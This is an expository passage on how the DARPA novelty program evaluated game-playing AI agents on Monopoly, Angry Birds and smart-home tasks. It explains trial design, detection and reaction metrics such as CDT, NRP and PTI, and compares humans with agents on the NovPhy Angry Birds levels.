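In a user study, the calculated difficulties were consistent with those for human players. The method covers only detection, and it assumes an agent that knows exactly how normal objects move and never misses a deviation. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the difficulty for real agents.

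### Domain complexity as a predictor

Doctor and colleagues looked for a more general way to predict difficulty. They distinguish the complexity of a domain, meaning its range of possibilities, from the difficulty of a particular novelty within it. Intrinsic complexity does not depend on the agent. It includes the number and variety of things in the environment and the ways of completing the task. They use the eight types as a checklist for the things in the environment. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent's goals, plans, scoring and skills. For example, a big rock is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a robot bulldozer.

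For tasks that involve acting, they represent the domain as a graph in which actions link one state to another. They propose three kinds of measure:

- **Dimensionality** is the number of possible states and actions, along with the length of the paths to the goal.
- **Sparsity** is the rarity of successful paths. In a very sparse domain, one wrong move can put the goal out of reach for good.
- **Heterogeneity**, which the longer paper calls diversity, is how much the available actions and their results vary from state to state.

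These measures can move in opposite directions. A boulder in a maze makes the environment more complex because it adds a new class of object, but it makes the task simpler if it blocks a wrong path. A complex environment also doesn't always make a task hard. A real street contains far more than a chessboard, but driving forward one yard is easier than beating a strong chess player.

Doctor and colleagues also describe measuring a task's difficulty by the simplest agent that can do it, an approach proposed by Pereyda and Holder. They used deep Q-learning agents, which rely on a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The agents learned CartPole under one value of gravity and then faced another. Difficulty was the fewest network layers an agent needed to balance the pole for 100 seconds, or for the full 200. Agents needed more layers for the full time, especially when gravity increased.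 The resulting number applies only to one family of agents, and an evaluator has to train and test them to get it.

DARPA wanted measures of novelty that matched its difficulty for AI systems, but Holder and colleagues report that the program found no clear set of independent variables (factors an experimenter can set in advance) that determine how difficult a task is. Type, size of change and domain complexity all fail as general predictors, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent's abilities. Holder and colleagues leave the search for features that make adaptation fundamentally harder to future research. Without such a scale, a score on "hard" Monopoly novelties cannot be compared directly with a score on "hard" Angry Birds novelties. However, an evaluator can measure how much a baseline agent's performance falls on the same novelties.

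## How blind trials were run and scored

To measure the effect of a novelty, evaluators ran the agent under test and a baseline agent through the same games or tasks. The baseline agent was competent but had no means of handling novelty. Evaluators then compared the two agents' scores before and after the novelty appeared. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022), from the Australian National University and the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the procedure and a set of measures. Holder and colleagues later published the program's final list of measures, which differs from the earlier set in ways that change the results.

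### One trial from start to finish

An instance is one attempt at the task, such as one game of Monopoly or one level of Angry Birds. A trial is a sequence of instances with at most one change in it. Both agents begin with knowledge of the normal domain only. Their builders may train them on it or program them for it, but no training instance contains the test novelty. The trial then goes as follows:

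1. The agent attempts a series of normal instances, once each and in a fixed order. It does not know how many there will be.
2. At an undisclosed point, the evaluators switch to instances that contain the novelty. Musliner and colleagues call this pushing the "Red Button".
3. Every later instance in the trial contains the same novelty. The agent does not know how many remain and cannot retry earlier ones.
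4. For each instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also declares a threshold, and an estimate above the threshold counts as a report of novelty.
5. At the end, the evaluators reset the agent to its original state.

Agents can learn during a trial but are reset before the next one, so that they don't start a second trial of the same novelty already knowing about it. Evaluators need many trials of each novelty because dice rolls and level layouts affect scores. They also vary how far into a trial the novelty appears.

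A novelty that persists through a trial can still vary from game to game. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how this worked in the program's early Monopoly evaluations. If the novelty was extra dice, the simulator could draw a number between three and five at the start of each game, and that range stayed fixed for the rest of the trial.

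Trial lengths varied across domains and evaluations, as the three examples in the table show. The Monopoly figures come from *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), whose agent was tested by the University of Southern California team. The smart-home figures come from *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025), where the agent had to identify a resident's activity from sensor readings.

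| Domain | Instance | Point of change | Length of trial | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | One level | After 10 to 20 levels | 100 further levels | 50 per novelty |
| Monopoly | One game | Undisclosed, for example the fifth game | 100 games | At least 600 in all, for more than 60 novelties |
| Smart home | One day of sensor data | Between days 30 and 50 | 200 days | 90 per type of novelty, 30 at each grade of difficulty |

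In Monopoly, the agent played against three opponents that the evaluation team had programmed, as *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) also reports. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a rule change also affects the opponents. If they handle it badly, the agent can win more games after the change without having learned anything.

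### The firewall between evaluators and agent builders

Holder and colleagues justify the firewall by arguing that testing an agent on novelties its own developers created misrepresents what it can do in an open world, and that the resulting applications often fail in deployment.

In its solicitation, DARPA originally expected the evaluation teams to give their novelty generators to the agent teams for use in evaluations, and the agent teams to share the results. According to Musliner and colleagues, the developers of each simulator instead ran the evaluations themselves, using "unrevealed" novelties. They list this among the new features of the research.

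The simulator developers gave agent builders a very small set of example novelties of different types. For Monopoly, teams could also test their agents with a public example generator, while the evaluators kept a separate generator and a library of about 45 to 50 novelties for the real evaluations. The evaluators occasionally released a few novelties they had already used, so that teams could see where their agents had failed before the next round. Teams also invented practice novelties, which the builders of the smart-home agent, for instance, used to decide how often it should retrain.

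The agents' builders knew the domain, the general types of novelty and some examples, but not the particular change their agent would face. This was less demanding than a real open world, where even the list of types might be incomplete, but much stricter than letting researchers write their own tests.

In Thai and colleagues' evaluation, the evaluation team also knew nothing about the agent's architecture or methods. This guards against bias in the choice of novelties. An evaluator who knew that an agent checked every rent payment, for example, could make it look good by changing rents, or bad by changing something else.

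Software can leak information that the evaluators meant to hide. For example, a new type of object might appear in the simulator's messages as an unfamiliar field, and an agent could announce a novelty whenever the format changed. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore relied on good faith. Agents were supposed to use only their existing model of the game and what any player could observe, and not to exploit such cues deliberately. Before each formal evaluation, the evaluators also ran every agent in a "bake-in" period to check that it did not crash.

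### What agents were told

The smart-home agent received no information about the type of novelty or whether there was any. Musliner and colleagues write that the button was pushed in "some trials", so an agent could not assume that a change was coming. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents are told to expect at most one change per trial, so an agent that has found one can stop looking.

The hints that DARPA's solicitation had allowed for would have limited a test to measuring accommodation. If evaluators announce the change, the agent cannot lose time by detecting it late or harm its own play by reacting to a false alarm.

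In the smart home, reporting a novelty also had a practical benefit for the agent. A Monopoly player can see how it is doing during the game, but a program that labels somebody's activity as "cook" or "wash dishes" can't tell from the sensors whether it was right. Holder, Eaves and colleagues gave the agent feedback on its answers only after it had reported a novelty, so an agent that delayed its report to be safe would lack the information it needed to adapt. This restriction may have been less strict than it sounds, because the same paper also describes the environment as giving the agent its running accuracy after every prediction. An agent that kept count could use this to work out whether its latest answer was right.

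### Scoring detection

A correctly detected trial (CDT) is one in which the agent reports a change at least once after the novelty appears and never before. For a set of trials $T$, let $FP_t$ be the number of normal instances in trial $t$ on which the agent reports a novelty, and $TP_t$ the number of novel instances on which it does. The CDT score is the share of trials that meet the definition:

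$$\mathrm{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The false-positive score is the share of trials with any false alarm at all:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[FP_t > 0\right]$$

Pinto and colleagues call this the percentage of wrongly detected trials. When every trial in a set contains a novelty, the share of trials in which the agent never detected anything is 1 minus the sum of the two scores.

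A false alarm one game before the change spoils a trial just as much as one at the start. Pinto and colleagues argue that an agent cannot know how many normal instances remain, so an alarm deserves no credit for happening to fall close to the change.

The third measure is speed. Let $C$ be the set of correctly detected trials and $n_t$ the number of novel instances that the agent lets pass before its first report. The average number of instances to detect novelty (IDN) is

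$$\mathrm{IDN} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} n_t$$

Holder and colleagues call the same quantity FN-CDT, short for false negatives in correctly detected trials. An agent that reports a change on the first novel instance scores 0. *NovPhy* (2023), a later set of Angry Birds tests, also counts the instance on which the agent reports the change, so the same agent would score 1.

IDN leaves out the trials in which the agent failed, which can make an agent that notices only obvious changes look better than it is. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, included failures when they averaged detection times in a blind Monopoly test. Every successful detection took one step, but the average was 5.86 steps because it included the length of the games in which the agent missed the novelty. The program's convention would have left those games out of the average,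 and the misses would have shown up only in the CDT score.

An agent may improve its CDT score by waiting to report novelty, since a late report is less likely to come before the change. Holder, Eaves and colleagues point out that waiting also raises the delay score, and that an agent that waits can still report too early if it does not know when the novelty will arrive.

### Scoring the reaction

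Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's performance after the novelty with the baseline's performance before it. Write $P_\alpha$ for the average score of the agent under test and $P_\beta$ for that of the baseline. Holder and colleagues define NRP as a plain ratio:

$$\mathrm{NRP}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}$$

Pinto and colleagues had earlier used a normalized form, which always lies between 0 and 1 when scores are not negative:

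$$\mathrm{NRP}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}} + P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}$$

An agent that performs as well after the change as the baseline did before it scores 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. A published NRP of 0.5 could therefore mean full recovery or half the baseline's normal performance, depending on the formula.

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the novelty. It is the agent's share of their combined score:

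$$\mathrm{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

Here 0.5 means that the agent does no better than a baseline that makes no attempt to adapt.

Evaluators calculate both measures over all the novel instances and over parts of them. Initial NRP and initial PTI cover the first 10% of the instances after the change, when the agent has had little time to respond. Asymptotic PTI covers the last 10%, when an agent that can adapt should have done so. Pinto and colleagues used the asymptotic formula too, under the name asymptotic novelty reaction performance. They added a double-ended measure (DNRP), which compares the agent with itself:

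$$\mathrm{DNRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{last}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{first}} + P_{\alpha,\text{last}}}$$

A value above 0.5 means the agent improved between the first and last stretches of novel instances. A value near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the agent may have adapted immediately or not at all. The program's final list omits DNRP, though comparing initial and asymptotic PTI gives much the same information. Chadwick and colleagues planned to use all three of Pinto and colleagues' reaction measures in the military simulation.

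Suppose the baseline averages 80 points before the novelty and 40 throughout the period after it. The agent under test averages 60 after the novelty, with 45 over the first tenth of the novel instances and 70 over the last tenth.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRP, ratio form | 60 / 80 | 0.75 |
| NRP, normalized form | 60 / (80 + 60) | 0.43 |
| Initial NRP, ratio form | 45 / 80 | 0.56 |
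| PTI | 60 / (60 + 40) | 0.60 |
| Initial PTI | 45 / (45 + 40) | 0.53 |
| Asymptotic PTI | 70 / (70 + 40) | 0.64 |
| DNRP | 70 / (45 + 70) | 0.61 |

The agent has recovered three quarters of normal performance, does clearly better than the baseline, and is still improving.

For a single trial, the ratio form of NRP, $R$, converts to the normalized form as $R/(1+R)$. Averages over many trials do not convert exactly. If an agent has ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 in two trials, the mean is 1, which looks like full recovery. The normalized values are 0.33 and 0.60, and their mean of 0.47 looks like a slight loss.

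Definitions of novelty reaction performance varied. Kejriwal and Thomas describe it as the percentage change in the agent's own share of games won, with no baseline in the formula. Thai and colleagues divided their agent's win rate by a fixed baseline rate of 65% and reported the result as a percentage, so an agent that won every game would score 154%. Their agent already scored well above 100% in the games before the novelty, so a score above 100% afterwards does not by itself show that the agent adapted.

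That last problem affects the standard measures too, because neither NRP nor PTI includes the agent's own performance before the change. The agent in the worked example would get the same NRP and PTI whether it had averaged 60 points beforehand and lost nothing, or 120 and lost half. The measures make sense only if the agent and the baseline start out about equal. Holder, Eaves and colleagues report that their smart-home agent sometimes beat the baseline before any novelty appeared, because its builders had tuned its classifier further. Some of its advantage after the change may then come from that tuning. Their software also outputs each agent's performance before and after the change, so readers can check for an earlier advantage.

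PTI can also mislead when scores are very low. If the baseline scores 0 after the change and the agent scores 1 out of 100, PTI is 1, the highest possible value, whereas NRP would show that the agent had achieved almost nothing.

### Bonus, hazard and neutral novelties

A novelty can make a task easier or harder. If a Monopoly board gains valuable properties that any player can buy cheaply, a good player may win more often than before, while many extra taxes could have the opposite effect. Pinto and colleagues sort novelties by comparing the best performance any agent could reach after the change with the baseline's performance before it. The novelty is a bonus if the best possible performance is higher, a hazard if it is lower, and neutral if it is about the same.

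NRP depends heavily on this category. A hazard puts the old level of performance out of reach, so the normalized form stays below 0.5 however well the agent adapts. With a bonus, an agent can exceed 0.5 without adapting. PTI removes most of this effect by putting both agents in the same changed world.

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, classify novelties by their effect on a particular agent's plans:

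- A prohibitive novelty leaves the agent with no working plan until it learns about the novelty.
- An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, though the agent may not need that action.
- A beneficial novelty makes a shorter plan possible.
- A nuisance novelty neither helps nor gets in the way.

The two schemes can classify the same novelty differently. Suppose an agent in a crafting game can now obtain an essential ingredient only by trading with a newcomer. The novelty is prohibitive for an agent that doesn't know this, because it cannot finish the task. But if trading takes no more effort than the old method, an informed agent can score as well as before, so the novelty is neutral by Pinto and colleagues' definition.

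### The Angry Birds demonstration

Pinto and colleagues tried their measures on two agents, A and B, built to handle novelty in Angry Birds. They created 18 novelties and ran 50 trials of each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels and 100 novel ones. Since no single Angry Birds agent was clearly the best, they used the average score of three past competition entrants as the baseline.

They first compared CDT with the usual measures for classifiers. Accuracy is the share of levels that the agent correctly labels as normal or novel. Balanced accuracy averages the agent's success rates on normal and novel levels, so that the larger group does not dominate. An agent that never reports a novelty has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because it is right about every normal level and wrong about every novel one. An agent that always reports a novelty also gets 0.5. Both agents are useless as detectors,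 and both score zero on CDT.

| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | CDT | Trials with false alarms | Instances to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 1 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0% | 10% | None detected |
| B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 54% | 0% | 52.9 |
| A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84% | 16% | 8.8 |
| B, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |

Balanced accuracy was the same in the first two cases, although A never detected novelty 1 correctly and B detected novelty 8 in more than half of the trials. A's recall, the share of novel levels that it flagged, was 0.10, the same as the share of trials in which it raised a false alarm. Most likely, A raised an alarm too early in five of the 50 trials and kept it up, so every novel level that followed counted as a success.

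B's recall on novelty 8 was only 0.04, which makes its result there look less solid. If B had kept reporting the novelty after each first alarm, it would have flagged about a quarter of all the novel levels, so its alarms must have been intermittent. Pinto and colleagues assume in their measures that an agent keeps reporting a change once it has detected it. For agents that don't, they suggest counting only the trials in which the reports continue to the end. B would probably have scored much lower on that count.

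On novelty 15, the two agents had the same accuracy, but A raised false alarms in 16% of its trials and B raised none. False alarms barely affect accuracy because normal levels make up only about an eighth of each trial.

For the reaction measures, Pinto and colleagues compared the first and last ten novel levels of each trial, using the normalized form of NRP.

| Agent and novelty | Category | NRP | Asymptotic PTI | DNRP |
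|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B, novelty 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| B, novelty 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| A, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A had a higher NRP on novelty 2 than B had on novelty 14. But B had the higher asymptotic PTI, because it did much better than the baseline on novelty 14, while A only roughly matched the baseline on novelty 2, where the baseline also did well.

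The two measures differ most on Novelty 15. B's NRP of 0.12 corresponds to about 14% of what the baseline scored before the change, but its asymptotic PTI of 0.74 means that by the end it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline on the same levels. (Both conversions are rough because the published figures are averages over trials.) The novelty made the game so hard that even a low score was comparatively good.

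Pinto and colleagues conclude that B had adapted to novelty 15, but their figures make this uncertain. B reported the change only after about eight novel levels, so in a typical trial most of the first ten levels came before detection. If detection had triggered a better strategy, B should have scored more in the last ten levels than in the first ten, but its DNRP of 0.50 means that it did not. Either B adapted before it was confident enough to report the change, or its ordinary way of playing happened to suit the changed game. Holder and colleagues allow for the second possibility in describing the method, which recognizes "robust" agents that do not adapt but are resilient to a particular change.

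By contrast, A correctly detected novelty 15 in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average, but scored essentially nothing on the levels that followed.

### When trial sets reward false alarms

Musliner and colleagues found that false positives can raise an agent's CDT score if most trials contain a novelty. Their agent once included a detector for Angry Birds that raised alarms semi-randomly. When they removed it, the share of trials with false alarms fell, as they had hoped, but CDT fell too.

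A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a trial with 15 normal instances followed by 100 novel ones, about the proportions in the Angry Birds demonstration. Suppose an agent pays no attention to the game and raises an alarm at random on 2% of instances. The chance that it stays silent through the normal phase is $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%. The chance that it stays silent through the whole trial is $0.98^{115}$, or about 10%. Its expected CDT score is the difference:

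$$0.98^{15} - 0.98^{115} \approx 0.64$$

This agent would "correctly detect" 64% of novelties, more than B did on novelty 8, with an average delay of about 34 instances, shorter than B's. But it would also raise false alarms in 26% of trials, while B raised none. A CDT score is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive score next to it.

Longer normal phases help somewhat. With 40 normal instances out of 200, similar to the smart-home trials, a random agent can achieve at most about 53%. Including trials with no novelty helps more, because the agent with the 2% alarm rate would raise a false alarm in about nine out of ten trials of 115 normal instances. In practical use, most days have no novelty, so an agent that does well in a test where nearly every trial contains novelty could still bother its operators with false alarms.

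### Changes an agent never meets, and bugs

Under CDT, an agent also fails a trial if it misses a change it could not have observed. Thai and colleagues' agent detected only 80% of the hard relation novelties in Monopoly, which they attribute to novelties that appear only after a particular action. One rule applied only to a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive and difficult to collect. In some trials the agent never owned them all, so its game was identical to the normal one. An evaluator could record whether each novelty had a visible effect and separately score the trials in which it had none. The alternative is to expect agents to explore, which makes them lose games.

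Simulator bugs can also distort the scores. Musliner and colleagues included "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among the lessons from their first 18 months of evaluations. If a block suddenly stops breaking, the agent's expectations are violated, whatever the cause. If the cause is a bug in the normal phase, the agent's report counts as a false alarm, even though it correctly noticed that the world was not behaving as its model predicted. If the code that inserts the novelty has a side effect, the agent may detect the side effect and get credit for detecting the novelty. The bake-in period could catch crashes, but probably not these faults.

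Some novelties look like malfunctions. In a demonstration version of Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas turned every colored property green except the two most expensive ones. If different players bought those two, neither would give theirs up, and players who could not adapt would keep collecting $200 per lap indefinitely. A game without a winner lowers an agent's win rate even though no other player has beaten the agent.

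### Secrecy and peer review

Because of the firewall, researchers often published results without knowing what the tests had consisted of. Peng and colleagues report that their agent detected 73.8% of the novelties in the University of Southern California's Monopoly test, with no false positives. They could not describe the novelties it missed, because the evaluators kept these secret to prevent the team from tailoring the agent to them. Peng and colleagues observed that the agent's win rate had not always dropped in those games, so some of the missed novelties may have needed no response, but neither they nor their readers could confirm this.

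Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes results hard for reviewers to verify, but they consider it essential for building open-world agents. In some cases the evaluators became co-authors after the tests. Goel and colleagues' paper, which reports tests on "concealed novelties" by a dedicated evaluation team, lists two authors from the University of Texas at Dallas, which supplied the Minecraft-based domain. The smart-home paper also has authors from both the evaluation team and the company that built the agent. Co-authorship allows a paper to describe the test accurately, but it also gives the evaluators a share in the agent's success.

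Publishing the tests afterwards is a more complete remedy. Holder, Eaves and colleagues told the agent's developers what the smart-home novelties were after the evaluation finished, and they released the novelty generator and the data needed to reproduce the trials. Anyone can now rerun the comparison, but future developers can also study those novelties in advance, so a new blind test would need different ones.

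## Angry Birds as a test of physical reasoning under novelty

The Australian National University team, which worked on the program's Angry Birds tests, has published its simulator, a large set of test levels and a study of how people handle the same novelties. Pinto and colleagues chose the game partly because solving a level requires reasoning about how objects move in complicated structures, and partly because researchers can easily vary its physics.

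### The Science Birds simulator

Researchers use a clone called Science Birds because the original Angry Birds is not open source. The player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltered by blocks of wood, ice or stone. Pigs, birds and blocks lose health points with each collision and disappear when they have none left. Platforms never move. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021), which presents an earlier test with ordinary levels, reports that the simulation is deterministic and that four of the five types of bird have a special power the player can trigger in flight.

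*Science Birds Novelty* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the game that the team modified for novelty. At any time, an agent can request a color screenshot of 480 by 640 pixels or a list of the objects in it. The list gives each object's outline, its mix of colors and an identifying number for tracking it as it moves. Agents that use the list don't have to recognize objects in an image, where mistakes can hide how well they reason about physics. Neither the screenshot nor the list includes mass or friction, so an agent has to infer these from how things move.

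The agent chooses how far and in what direction to pull the bird back, and when to trigger its power. After that, it can't affect the shot. An agent passes a level if it destroys all the pigs with the birds supplied. The game also awards points for things such as destroying blocks.

### Making novelties that matter

At a 2021 conference, the team presented *Novelty Generation Framework for AI Agents in Angry Birds Style Physics Games* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), which covers creating changes for games of this kind in general. In the simulator that Xue and colleagues describe, an evaluator specifies what the novelty is, where it appears in a level and when it enters the trial.

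The 12 sample novelties include pairs that differ only in what the agent can see. In one pair, the first novelty adds a new type of block with a linear drag (resistance to motion) of 25, while wood normally has 1. The second gives ordinary wood blocks the same drag without changing their appearance, so an agent has to move one to discover the change. Another sample novelty doubles the points for wood blocks. An agent that ignores this can pass every level as before, and its score will still rise, so a good result there is no evidence of adaptation.

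*NovPhy*, the team's main set of test levels, therefore has two conditions for its levels. First, in every solution, the novelty must affect at least one of the bird's initial impact, the motion that follows and the final collision that destroys the pig. Second, the solution must differ from the one for a matching normal level, so that an agent cannot succeed by repeating its old shot. The second condition makes detection much easier, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. The team accepted this because it cared more about adaptation.

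To keep the levels solvable, the designers made a template for each kind of level by hand. A program then produces variations by moving objects and adding distracting ones, within limits the designers set for each template, such as which objects the bird must be able to reach and where certain objects may go. The designers supply 350 levels per template. *Physics-Based Novel Task Generation* (2025) later automated the design for 12 physical scenarios, and its tests measure whether levels can be solved as intended and whether any can be solved by accident.

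### NovPhy's forty combinations

*NovPhy* uses five of the fifteen scenarios in the Phy-Q test. In one, the player destroys the target with a single force, and in another with several. In the other three, the player has to make an object roll, fall or slide onto the target. *NovPhy* combines each scenario with one novelty from each of the eight types in the novelty hierarchy, which gives 40 combinations, each with a normal counterpart.

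| Type | Change in the game |
|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new color |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | A column of rising air pushes harder |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects repel one another and attract other objects |
| Relations | The slingshot moves from the left side to the right |
| Environments | Gravity pulls upward |
| Goals | The column of air pushes down instead of up |
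| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies and pushes objects to the right |

In the rolling levels with inverted gravity, for example, the player has to reach the pig using a ball that rolls up a ramp. Some of the classifications are strained. The designers call the column of air, which is also present in the normal game, an agent with a goal so that they can create "action" and "goal" novelties. The player experiences these as a stronger force and a force in the opposite direction.

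### The agents

The designers tested eleven agents, none of which came from the program's own agent teams:

- **Hand-written players.** Datalab and Eagle's Wing choose among several strategies, such as hitting pigs or knocking down structures. Pig Shooter picks a pig at random and fires at it.
- **Trained players.** One, called DQN, uses deep Q-learning, as the agents in the CartPole difficulty test did. The other, called Relational, adds a component for relationships between objects. Each came in three versions, which kept the trained network fixed, continued training it after the novelty, or used an adaptation method called NAPPING. NAPPING keeps the old policy and looks for new actions only in situations where the old ones fail.
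- **Naive Adapt.** This agent shoots at pigs until the novelty arrives, then tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay. When one works, it repeats that combination until it fails.
- **A random player.**

Each agent played 40 trials of every combination, and each trial had 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 novel ones. The designers trained a separate copy of each DQN and Relational agent on the normal levels of each combination. They also told all seven learning agents when the novelty began, so only the hand-written and random players had to detect it.

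Performance is the share of levels passed. If $p_i$ is the share of trials in which a player passes the $i$-th novel level, and there are $n$ novel levels, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{AUS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad \mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} p_i$$

The area under the success curve (AUS) is the pass rate over all the novel levels, so faster adaptation raises it. Asymptotic performance (AP) is the pass rate over the last $m$ levels, where $m$ was 20 for agents.

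### The human study

The 47 volunteers were aged 20 to 35, and none was experienced at Angry Birds. Each played ten trials, so about a dozen people played each combination. The ten trials took 25 to 30 minutes in total. Each trial had one to four normal levels and only four novel ones. After each level, the players indicated whether they had noticed a novelty. Their AP is calculated over the last two levels.

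People detected the novelty in 96% of trials and needed an average of 1.07 novel levels to do so, where 1 means immediate detection. They were worst at detecting the stronger column of air in single-force levels. Nothing looked different, and a slightly different aim was enough to pass, so some players adapted without noticing it. When the air pushed downward in rolling levels, the required shot changed much more, and players who missed the novelty passed significantly fewer levels. In five of the 40 combinations, players who took longer to notice the change also did worse at the end, with correlations between −0.6 and −0.7.

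The hand-written agents detected far fewer novelties. These figures are averages over the eight types.

| Player | Correctly detected trials | Novel levels to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 1.07 |
| Datalab | 45% | About 8 |
| Eagle's Wing | 45% | About 10 |
| Random | 28% | About 15 |
| Pig Shooter | 15% | About 5 |

This comparison is weak evidence of whether a program can notice a fan or an upside-down world, because the agents' detectors monitored only the pass rate. They missed a new pink block unless it affected the results. A little luck was enough to change the random player's pass rate and set off an alarm, which probably explains how it beat Pig Shooter. The designers also tried several detector settings for each agent and reported the one with the highest detection rate, which favors the agents. But the agents had more chances to raise a false alarm, since they faced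 up to 40 normal levels and people faced at most four.

### How well people and agents adapted

The table gives AP as a percentage. The last row averages the eight types.

| Novelty | Humans | DQN, fixed | DQN, further training | DQN with NAPPING | Relational with NAPPING | Naive Adapt | Eagle's Wing | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 80 | 61 | 40 | 37 |
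| Agents | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 67 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Actions | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 63 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Interactions | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 72 | 33 | 30 | 10 |
| Relations | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environments | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 54 | 29 | 9 | 8 |
| Events | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 84 | 15 | 19 | 44 | 44 | 18 | 13 | 10 |

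The other Relational agents averaged about 13% with a fixed network and 16% with further training. Pig Shooter averaged 1%, and the random player averaged 2%.

Ordinary further training barely helped within 40 levels, whereas NAPPING roughly tripled the fixed networks' pass rate. The fixed DQN passed 65% of the levels with the new color without further training, so high scores on those levels are not good evidence of adaptation.

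On magnetic objects, both NAPPING agents had higher pass rates than people (75% and 72% against 69%), but the agents' rates come from their 21st to 40th novel levels and the human rate from the third and fourth. After four levels, the agents had not reached the human pass rate. Over all the novel levels, people averaged 74% on the eight types of novelty and the DQN with NAPPING averaged 41%, even though the agent had ten times as many levels in which to improve.

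The zeros for the moved slingshot and inverted gravity occurred because the learning agents relied on the simulator's planner and had no way to correct it. The planner calculates where to release a bird to hit a chosen target, but it assumes normal conditions. The random player did not use the planner, and passed 3% of the levels with inverted gravity, more than any other agent. Without those two novelties, people average 80% and the NAPPING agents just under 60%, so the planner accounts for nearly half of the overall gap.

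NAPPING also failed to help with storms. In the rolling version, the player must use the first bird to start the storm, which then helps the second shot reach the pig. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* (Xue, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the method's lead developer, NAPPING treats a shot in Angry Birds as a failure if it destroys no pigs. If the agents here used the same rule, they would have learned to avoid the shot that starts the storm. The rule may also explain their low pass rates of 11% and 16% in the scenario that requires several forces, if an early shot there helps without destroying a pig.

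### What the human lead means

Inexperienced players dealt with most of the novelties within four levels, which shows that the novelties are manageable. The results do not isolate the ability to adapt, because people were already much better at the ordinary game than agents of this kind. Xue reports that on ordinary Phy-Q levels with unfamiliar designs, people scored 83%, while the best hand-written agent passed 20% and the best trained one 14%. The difference is large, though the numbers are not exactly comparable because people could try each level up to five times, with a lower score for each extra attempt.

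People also had relevant experience from outside the game. A fan in Angry Birds is new to an agent trained only on normal levels, but a person already knows what fans do. People and agents therefore did not face equally novel situations under Boult and colleagues' experience-based definition.

The agents were also old or simple by 2026 standards. Datalab won the main Angry Birds AI competition in 2014 and 2015, and Eagle's Wing won it in 2017 and 2018. The trained agents were small networks that knew only this game. None was a language model or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, so the gap doesn't measure what current AI can do. Nobody appears to have published results for such models on these levels. *DeepPHY* (2025) tests vision-language models on 34 levels from the first chapter of the commercial game, using screenshots, but those levels contain no novelty,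 so a high score would not show how a model would respond if gravity changed.

### The AIBIRDS novelty track

AIBIRDS is an annual Angry Birds competition for AI agents that began in 2012. In 2021 its organizers, who included members of the Australian team, added a novelty track. Entrants did not know the novelties in advance. Xue and colleagues later listed the six they used:

- an egg-shaped object that costs 10,000 points when hit
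- a bird that slides along the ground
- red pigs
- a stronger launch for red birds
- a game turned upside down
- swapped color channels, which make everything look a different color

Each agent played ten trials per novelty and ten with no novelty, about 3,500 levels altogether. A trial with a novelty had between 0 and 10 normal levels, followed by exactly 40 novel ones, and entrants did not know these numbers. The winner was the agent with the most points on novel levels, and a level counted only if the agent destroyed every pig. A separate award for detection used the share of correctly detected trials, CDT, and the average number $N$ of novel levels up to and including the first report:

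$$\text{Detection score} = \mathrm{CDT} \times (40 - N)$$

| Agent | Team | Points (millions) | CDT | $N$ | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | University of Massachusetts Amherst | 49.7 | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 |
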